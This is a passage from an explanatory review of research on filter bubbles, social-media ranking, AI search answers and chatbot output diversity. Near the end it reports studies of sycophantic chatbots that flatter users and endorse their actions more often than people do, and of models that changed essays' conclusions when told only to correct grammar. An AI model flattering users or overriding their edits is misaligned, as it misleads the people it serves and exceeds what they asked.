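| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The effective number of source categories rose from 2.5 to almost the maximum of 3. Users with the changed feed also saw slightly fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation. They partly offset the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each cross-cutting post.

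Their attitudes did not measurably change. The surveys covered eight outcomes:

- affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other
- how extreme their ideology was
- how consistently their positions on issues matched their ideology
- how consistently their opinions of social and political groups did so
- how consistently their votes and opinions of candidates did so
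- partisan beliefs about election misconduct and results
- views of the electoral system
- respect for election norms

Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more for any of the eight. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very like-minded feeds, and none was statistically significant.

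This is strong evidence that three months of a more mixed Facebook feed has little effect on political attitudes. One reason may be that the experiment removed few political posts. The average participant with a normal feed saw 267 posts a day. If we apply the median shares for all users, about 18 of these were political and 10 of those came from like-minded sources, so the experiment removed perhaps three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants were also exposed to political views through television, friends and a presidential campaign.

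For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content in the experiment. Increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good. The result also fits Nguyen's view that exposure has no effect on an echo chamber, but the experiment can't confirm this because the share of cross-cutting posts rose by only seven percentage points.

### The X experiment

A related study from the same collaboration switched Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, and also found no effect on political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that such studies had missed an effect by testing what happens when ranking is turned off rather than on. If ranking changes people soon after they first encounter it, turning it off later may not reverse the change.

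In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users without X's involvement and paid them to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed and a quarter on the chronological one. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

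Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved.

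Turning the algorithm off did not reverse this. People who left the algorithmic feed moved an estimated 0.02 standard deviations to the right, which was indistinguishable from zero. A symmetrical effect would have moved them about 0.12 to the left. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation.

#### What the algorithm added

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then classified the posts by political leaning and type of account.

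| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest change was the loss of more than half of the posts from news organisations. Conservative posts increased more than liberal ones for both sides. Their share of the political posts users saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

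The algorithm tilted both groups' feeds toward conservative posts, and the gap between them shrank slightly, from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points. Democrats received a little more cross-cutting content, whereas an algorithm that enclosed users in their existing views would have shown them fewer conservative posts. Republicans and independents received a little more of what they mostly had already. As Pariser predicted, however, the algorithm added activists from a user's own side more than activists from the other.

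One company's ranking can tilt everybody's information in the same direction, much as a parish heard one approved sermon. This differs from perfect filter bubbles, in which left and right drift apart but no one view gains an advantage. Measures of isolation between groups would not detect a common tilt, because they compare the groups with each other and not with what either would have seen without it.

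#### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues think newly followed accounts explain why the two switches had different effects. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The difference came largely from accounts run by conservative activists. The switch did not clearly change whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

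Once a user follows an account, its posts keep appearing in their chronological feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm with those of people who had not. In the first group's feeds, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. People who turned the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as people who left it on, because they kept the accounts it had encouraged them to follow.

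This also makes it harder to separate users' own choices from the effects of software. Researchers who find like-minded networks on X might attribute them to selective exposure, even though the algorithm first showed users many of the accounts they follow.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups of people, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may have differed in ways that made them easier to influence, and adjusting for age, education and similar traits cannot rule this out. The sample of people who recorded their feeds at the end was also small, at 599.

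#### Whether the tilt lasted

An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm of Twitter, now X, already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tilt in November 2024, in the weeks after the presidential election. They ran 1,120 X accounts, each controlled by a language model instructed to behave like a particular kind of American, and compared the accounts' algorithmic and chronological feeds.

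The algorithmic feed contained more toxic and polarising posts. It also showed more right-leaning posts to accounts on both sides, as in the earlier experiment. But left-leaning posts became rarer for right-leaning accounts, so the algorithm narrowed the political range of those accounts' feeds while widening it for left-leaning ones. The accounts were automated and prompted to like, follow or open replies at least once every five posts, which may have given the algorithm more data than many real users do. X has since replaced the ranking system that both studies examined.

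Ranking can also affect how people feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's X feeds. Moving these posts did change affective polarisation. The way opponents appear in a feed may therefore matter more than how often they appear.

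### YouTube

YouTube became the main example of the "rabbit hole", a stronger fear than the filter bubble, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues tested both ideas with 8,883 Americans on a website that looked like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers changed the mix of recommendations. Some participants always got two from each side of the issue, while others got three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other side.

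The slanted mix changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of what each group watched rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Policy attitudes barely changed, except in the third experiment, where conservatives shifted to the right by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted to the right by 0.05.

In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became more extreme, and others watched one that stayed equally extreme. This made no substantial difference to their attitudes either. When the researchers measured YouTube's real recommendations, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones, so YouTube seems to have rarely led users to increasingly extreme videos by then. YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2019, and it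 may have worked differently before.

The first video a moderate saw did affect their opinions, so the method could detect persuasion. The slanted mix replaced only one of four recommendations, though, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The experiments are good evidence that somewhat one-sided recommendations don't quickly radicalise people, but they don't show what happens to someone who watches every evening.

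Audits that use automated accounts have produced conflicting results about what YouTube recommends. Liu and colleagues describe one with 100,000 accounts, which found that the algorithm directed right-wing users to extreme content. In another, accounts copied the histories of real viewers of extremist videos and then switched to moderate ones, and the earlier history soon stopped affecting the recommendations. A third study asked real people to follow recommendations from their own accounts. It found only a modest link between their politics and the videos they were offered, and the recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone.

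Most of these audits may also have missed some of the data behind YouTube's recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, point out that recommendations can depend on which news sites people visit, because Google tracks visits to many of them. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly audited YouTube's politics in the United States. With only a left and a right to compare, they can't easily tell whether an algorithm favours one side or favours whoever is far from the centre.

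### Search engines

Pariser's original example of a filter bubble was a search engine, but the evidence on search engines is mostly against the idea. Bruns summarises three studies from 2018 that found large overlaps between the results shown to different people. In Germany, personalisation had only minor effects on the diversity of Google News results. In the United States, Google News sent people of different politics overwhelmingly to long-established national newspapers and broadcasters. A third study, of Google Search and Google News, explicitly rejected the idea that their algorithms create isolating bubbles. Gauthier and colleagues report that later work, including a study of web searches during the 2020 US election, also found little evidence of such bubbles.

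Pariser's two friends who searched for "BP" in 2010 may well have seen different pages, but such differences do not seem to have been typical in later years. Similar results can still lack range. If everyone gets the same few national outlets, the shared core is large but the effective number of sources is small. Users who would get identical results for the same query may also see different pages because they choose different search terms, such as "election fraud" and "voter suppression". All this concerns lists of links, not the AI-written answers that now appear above them.

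### What short experiments miss

The Facebook experiment lasted three months, the X experiment seven weeks and the YouTube sessions less than half an hour. Most people have used these platforms for years, and small effects could either build up or fade over that time. Suppose a feed makes people 0.015 standard deviations more polarised every three months, slightly less than the smallest effect on affective polarisation that the Facebook experiment could reliably detect (0.019). If nothing fades, the total after ten years is 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large change. If half of what has built up fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.03. The Facebook experiment could not reliably detect the effect in either case.

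Long use also affects the comparison group. By 2020, both groups of Facebook users had already chosen friends and pages and formed opinions, often under years of influence from the ranking system. An experiment that changes the feed at that point measures the effect of a different feed on people whom the old one has already influenced. The part of the X experiment in which people turned the algorithm on comes closer to a first encounter, but those participants were also existing users, and many had probably seen the algorithmic feed before.

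Both experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers may write more of them, and these posts reach people whatever feed they use. This effect would appear equally in both groups of an experiment, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Nyhan and colleagues checked whether the effects depended on age or on how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign that they did. This is some evidence against a slow build-up, but the check would not detect an effect that occurs in a person's first few months on a platform and then levels off, as Gauthier and colleagues suspect happens on X.

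## What AI search puts before readers

In AI search, a language model writes an answer from retrieved web pages and cites some of them. Many search engines now place such an answer above their list of links, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can also search the web and reply this way. People who would otherwise choose pages from a list may read the answer without opening any, so what they encounter depends more on what the system has already selected.

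### From question to answer

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, explain how most AI search systems work. The system splits a complex question into smaller queries, runs them on the live web or a stored collection of pages, ranks the results and keeps the most relevant passages. The language model then summarises these passages and links to some of the pages.

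When an AI search system splits a question into smaller queries, it can show readers information they wouldn't have looked for. If someone asks whether a town should close its centre to cars, the system might search separately for the effects on shops, air quality and disabled residents. A person using an ordinary search engine might type the question once and never think of the other searches. But if none of the smaller queries concerns bus fares, the answer probably won't mention them.

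Trivial changes in wording can affect which sources appear. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for instance by turning "what is" into "what's". They scored the similarity of the sources before and after from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to the top of the list. Two identical searches scored 0.86 for Google's ordinary results and 0.69 for AI Overviews, the AI answers that Google places above them. After the edits, the scores were 0.74 and 0.49. Two people can therefore get different sources for the same question even if Google knows nothing about either of them.

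Websites can keep their content out of answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, by blocking one of Google's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results but never among Gemini's citations, and all 21 had blocked the crawler.

The summary then omits most of the retrieved text and can introduce errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from AI Overviews against the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. A summary can also take one side where a list of links would show several. On debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, Grossman and colleagues found that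 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The opposing case may still have appeared further down.

Citations can restore some of the lost range, since readers can follow them to the full pages. But a row of links can make an answer look better supported than it is. A few hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one of them, a satirical Facebook post, said he had won. Villagers who heard a rumour from the market were often in the same position as the reader of that answer, with one source that looked like several.

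Google also decides whether to show an AI answer at all. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent Google the same queries in 2024 and 2025. AI Overviews answered 1% of the Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Since the queries were the same, a change at Google must have altered what people in many countries read about the disease. Google did not announce any such decision, and users had no easy way to notice it.

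### How many people see AI answers

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%). The trade publication Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in the UK and the US.

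AI Overviews reach far more people, because they appear without anyone asking for them. Xu and colleagues cite Google's figure of more than 2 billion users. How often the overviews appear depends heavily on the type of search, as the table shows. The table includes two further studies. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with the Chinese search engine Baidu.

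| Study | Date | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | everything the 900 Americans looked up on Google | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | August–September 2025 | a sample drawn mostly from collections of questions, sent from the US | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 searches that real users had made | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | 13.7% |
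| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | the questions among them | 64.7% |
| Li and colleagues | June–July 2026 | 499 English queries that people had once typed into Bing | 97.0% |

Full questions usually produce an AI Overview, while names and headlines often don't, so the rows do not form a trend. But when Aral and colleagues repeated the same queries in the United States, the share that produced an AI Overview rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. Google seems to show AI Overviews less often for breaking news. Grossman and colleagues got one for only 8.1% of trending searches, but for 93.8% of questions about what a particular politician was known for.

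Few readers of AI Overviews click through to the cited sources. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when they saw an overview (26% against 16%). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query, but they may still arise because overviews appear for questions that need less reading.

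A randomised experiment shows that Google's AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a browser extension that gave some users the normal Google Search and others a version without the overviews. PPC Land reports that the study covered 1,065 people. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without a click rose by 34.5%. Agarwal and Sen point out in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that users did not find searching more satisfying with the overviews.

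The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all its respondents said they "always or often" click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mainly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share was 42%, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). These figures are self-reported and may be too high. Chatbot users were more likely than other respondents to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to say they wanted more detail.

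By reducing visits to websites, AI search could eventually narrow the range of material it can retrieve. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and those pages earn nothing from a reader who stays on Google. They also cite a study estimating that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, although AI was not necessarily the only cause. Aral and colleagues predict that publishers may do less original reporting as a result.

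### The Washington Post experiment

The best evidence on how AI answers affect the range of a person's news comes from one newspaper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched its AI search tool. The newspaper split 37,561 readers into two groups, assigning each reader when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw ordinary search results, and the other 10,922 saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the ordinary results. Both groups searched the same archive.

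Lee and colleagues used a program to sort 370,654 articles into topics, and kept 58 topics. An article could belong partly to several topics. They gave each AI answer the average topic mix of the articles it cited, and counted the answer as one opened article. Their shared core was the 14 topics that reached the most control readers. They calculated the effective number of topics with a formula that gives rare topics somewhat more weight than 1/Σp² does.

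| Measure | Ordinary search | AI search, answers and opened articles | AI search, opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Other information per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.76 |
| Readers who encountered a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
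| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |

When Lee and colleagues counted both answers and articles, shared information rose by 69%, each reader's range of topics widened, and attention moved away from the most popular topics. By these figures, AI search did not cause the narrowing that Pariser feared or the loss of common experience that worried Sunstein.

Both changes were possible because readers received more information both inside and outside the shared core. The amount outside it nearly doubled, so the core's share of the total fell from 50% to 46%. Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often than readers without them. After a search, they were less likely to open an ordinary result (32.1% versus 52.9%) and more likely to search again (21.6% versus 10.4%). They opened a cited article after 14.3% of their searches. Readers may have searched again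 because the answer made them curious or because it didn't help. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, whereas Google users were more likely to end their session when they saw an AI Overview.

The size of the gain in shared information depends on how much weight we give an AI answer relative to an article, because answers supplied 98% of the gain. Lee and colleagues' totals imply that an answer averaged at most about 120 words, while an opened article averaged about 1,200. If we count each answer as a tenth of an article, shared information rises by 8% instead of 69%. The total number of words in answers and opened articles rose by 14%. But an answer may contain the main point of several articles, and most people don't read every article to the end. Time on search pages rose by 58%, which suggests that many readers read the answers.

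The wider range of topics also depends partly on how it was measured. Lee and colleagues gave each answer the average topic mix of the articles it cited, so an answer citing five articles on five different topics got an effective number of 5, even if its text discussed only one of them. When they instead estimated topics from the text of the answers, the increase per reader was even larger, at 4.2 topics rather than about 1. The result therefore looks solid in direction but not in size. When they counted only the articles readers opened, the effective number per reader was 4.61, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.58 in the control group, though readers still shifted towards articles on less popular topics.

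The figures for individual range include only readers who encountered at least two articles or answers. Because each AI answer counted towards the two, 61% of the group with AI answers qualified, compared with 30% of the control group. The AI figures therefore include many people who would not have qualified without AI. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared two randomly chosen items per reader, but this does not make the qualifying readers in the two groups comparable. The Post did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers to the groups. The groups differed slightly before the first search, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

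The study measured topics, not viewpoints, which is a more important limit for the debate about filter bubbles. An article in favour of stricter immigration rules and one against them belong to the same topic, so if someone used to read both and now reads a summary of one, their reading would not appear narrower by this measure. The experiment also used a single newspaper's archive, which made the effective number of publishers 1 in both groups. Lee and colleagues warn that on services such as Google, a broader range of topics could go together with a narrower range of publishers.

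### Which sources AI answers cite

Audits of the wider web examine publishers, which the Post experiment could not do. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) submitted 11,000 real search queries, 1,000 on each of 11 subjects, to Google and to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They tested the model with web search ("Search GPT") and without it. Search GPT cited a median of 3 sources, while Google listed 9 or 10 links. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 57.8% of the queries and cited 7 sources on average. The researchers say an "answer bubble" forms when people get different information from different systems without being able to tell.

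They also compared the 100 sites that each system cited most often. About 40 sites were on both Search GPT's list and the list for Google's ordinary results, an overlap of 25% when measured as the sites on both lists divided by the sites on either. Encyclopaedias and reference works supplied 27.3% of Search GPT's citations and about 10% of Google's. Social media and forums supplied 0.1% of Search GPT's and 13.4% of Google's.

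Answers also became less tentative with search. Words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it, a fall of 40%. The share in AI Overviews was 1.0%, which is 60% below GPT-4o-mini's share without search. The 40% is the fairer estimate of search's effect, because the 60% compares two companies' models and the overviews covered only some of the queries. Some of the fall may be justified, since search can confirm details such as dates that would otherwise need hedging. The answers did not become more emphatic, as words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, though by less.

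An AI search answer may cite a page but take little from it. Huang and colleagues split the answers to a sample of queries into single facts and estimated how far each cited page supported them. AI Overviews drew on social media and forums 22 percentage points less than on the average source they cited. Most of an answer that cites Reddit comes from elsewhere, though a reader who sees the link might suppose that the answer reflects ordinary people's experience. The method exaggerates this gap to an unknown degree because it scores each page by its best-matching passage, which favours long pages, and forum posts are often short. A different scoring rule removed most of the disadvantage of short pages.

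GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the queries date from around 2018, so the results for Search GPT are a poor guide to current chatbots. The median of 3 sources looks especially out of date. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, found that they cited averages of roughly 7 to 15 sources per response. In Grossman and colleagues' data, AI Overviews cited slightly more pages (9.2) than the ordinary results listed (8.8). Li and colleagues counted an average of 16.7 different sites per English-language AI Overview in summer 2026.

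In the largest comparison of different systems, Zhang and colleagues found both narrowing and widening. They sent 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to ordinary Google and Bing search. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search. Grok gave no sources in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Yet 37% of all the sites in the study appeared only in AI search, 38% in both kinds, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary search. The 37% is partly a result of comparing six systems with two, since each additional system brings in some sites that the others missed. The AI systems also spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites.

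AI Overviews also draw on sources outside the links below them. Grossman and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.18 between the pages that the overview cited and the ordinary results for the same query. For two lists of nine pages, that would mean fewer than three pages in common. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the overview cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Readers who use both the overview and the ordinary results therefore have a wider choice of sources than either offers alone.

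Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to obscure ones, while Grossman and colleagues found the opposite. In Grossman and colleagues' study, the top thousand sites supplied 37.8% of Google's ordinary results and 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews, a difference so small that a different set of queries or ranking of websites could easily reverse it. The gap was larger for the first source listed (52.7% against 40.0%), which readers are most likely to notice.

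Researchers also disagree about whether AI search sends readers to better or worse sources. Aral and colleagues judged the sources of AI Overviews less credible than ordinary results. Xu and colleagues, who used a finer scale and trending queries, judged them more credible. In medicine, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and government and academic sites less often.

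A search engine's ownership can affect which sources readers see more than its use of AI does. In Baidu's Chinese-language answers, one site received 27.1% of all source references, compared with 6.6% for the top site in Google's Chinese-language answers. Baidu's own services were among the sites it cited most. Google also favors its own pages, though less strongly. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more often than the ordinary results did.

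### More topics from fewer sources

The Post experiment and the audits can both be right, because the audits count what a system offers, while the experiment counts what reaches the reader. Suppose an ordinary search about a flood lists ten pages from ten publishers, and the reader opens one. An AI search that draws its answer from four pages offers fewer sources, but the reader may get information from all four without opening any. If those pages also discuss insurance, farming and climate, the reader encounters more topics as well.

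An AI summary that cites four sources widens a reader's exposure less than it seems to if it relies mainly on one of them, or if three of them copied the fourth. The gain is larger for people who would otherwise have opened nothing. In Chapekis and colleagues' data, people clicked on no result in 85% of visits to search pages without an AI Overview, so at most they read the titles and short extracts. Even a summary of three sources can widen what these readers see. A careful reader who used to open five of the ten links and now stops at the summary sees a narrower range of material.

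Different sources can also provide the same information, as they usually do for a question about the boiling point of water. Li and colleagues found that only about 3% of the sites cited in either Baidu's or Google's Chinese-language answers appeared in both. Yet when they compared answers to the same questions, including Google's English ones, the median similarity in meaning was at least 0.70 out of 1 for every pair of systems. But two answers that discuss the same policy and reach opposite conclusions can also score high, so the scores can't be used to tell whether people who use different systems encounter the same opinions.

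None of the audits here followed the same people across publishers and recorded which viewpoints reached them. The closest evidence is that a third of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no. A reader who reads only that first line sees one side, even if the sources below it argue for both. The reader would have to read on or open the sources to find the disagreement, and people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits.

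## Uniform answers and personalised agreement in chatbots

Chatbots can affect what people encounter in two opposite ways. If millions of people ask the same model, they may all get much the same answer and become more alike. But if the model remembers each user and agrees with them, it may expose each one to little beyond the views they already hold. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users "sycophancy".

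Suppose the people of a town are evenly split over closing its centre to cars. There are ten arguments, five on each side, and each resident hears four. The table compares three ways they might hear them.

| Where residents hear arguments | What one resident hears | Arguments that two opponents share | Arguments that anyone in town hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance conversations | 4 at random | 1.6 on average | 10 |
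| A chatbot that gives everyone one answer | 2 from each side | 4 | 4 |
| A chatbot that agrees with each user | 4 from their own side | 0 | 8 |

Each person hears as many arguments as before. The uniform chatbot gives everyone both sides and a large shared core, but six arguments disappear from the town. The flattering chatbot keeps more arguments in circulation, but nobody hears the other side. Everyone in a camp hears the same four arguments, so users share a bubble with their camp rather than each being alone in one, as Pariser feared. One model can therefore produce both uniformity and personalised agreement by giving one standard answer to each kind of user.

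### How much the answers vary

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for a motto. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, using settings that allow answers to vary by chance. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

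Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both began a sentence about phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

These scores overstate how alike the answers are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

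Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. Two people who each asked once would both get a river in about 65% of cases (0.805 × 0.805). Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

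Neither team measured how often people compare time to a river, a common image in human writing. The studies show that models give certain answers especially often, but they don't show that someone who asks a chatbot gets less variety than someone who asks a few friends.

#### Claims about the world

Metaphors matter less to the debate about isolation than factual claims do. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and events in the history of 12 countries. They used 200 differently worded requests for each topic, split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated

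effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of claims with a particular meaning. This version gives rare claims more weight than 1/Σp² does. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.63.

Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families. GPT-5 made the most varied claims of any model, with an average effective number of 2,621 per topic. The top 40 pages from a Google search had 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the method probably understates the gap. Models made more varied claims when they retrieved web pages before answering than when they answered without retrieval. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

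These figures describe what a whole population could get from a model. Few people ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways or read 40 search results, so a single answer could contain more claims than the one page a searcher opens. The measure also counts true and false claims equally, so some of the extra variety on the web may consist of false claims.

The models' knowledge also leaned towards English-language accounts. Wright and colleagues matched claims about eight countries to Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five countries and the local version more for none. People who ask in English about another country's history are therefore likely to get the account English speakers already share.

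### When people write with a chatbot

Chatbots can also narrow what people pass on to one another. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 27 used it heavily, while the other 28 had it write less than 40% of their text, if any. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without access. If 30% of essays were neutral without AI, about 51% would be neutral with heavy use.

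The experiment controlled who had access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, which alone could explain some of the difference. The study also used only one question, and a language model judged which essays were neutral. Heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as other participants were but said the essays were less in their own voice, so a neutral essay is weak evidence that its writer had no opinion.

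Another part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes that took their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that took the essays in a shared direction, towards support for self-driving cars. Sometimes a model changed an essay's conclusion even when told only to correct the grammar.

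If many people use the same few models to edit their letters and posts, readers will encounter less disagreement than the writers feel. A medieval parish also looked more united than it was, because doubters were afraid to speak. Unlike those doubters, a writer who accepts a model's edit may not notice that it removed an opinion.

### Agreement with each user

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether films are getting longer or it just seems that way. The chatbot would probably confirm the impression, and would do the same if the person had said "shorter".

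*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. If both people in a quarrel consult such a chatbot, each may become more convinced that the other is to blame.

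#### One-sided questions

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment, tested whether the conversational format itself leads people to ask one-sided questions. In it, 115 Americans researched a disputed subject, such as universal health care, with either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems used the same balanced collection of documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The difference averaged 1 percentage point for ordinary search and 15 to 16 for the chatbots. People also wrote longer and more opinionated queries to the chatbots.

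The one-sided questions did not measurably change attitudes, and participants wrote equally one-sided essays whichever system they had used. However, when they later read one new article supporting their view and one opposing it, the difference in their agreement with the two articles was about twice as large among chatbot users.

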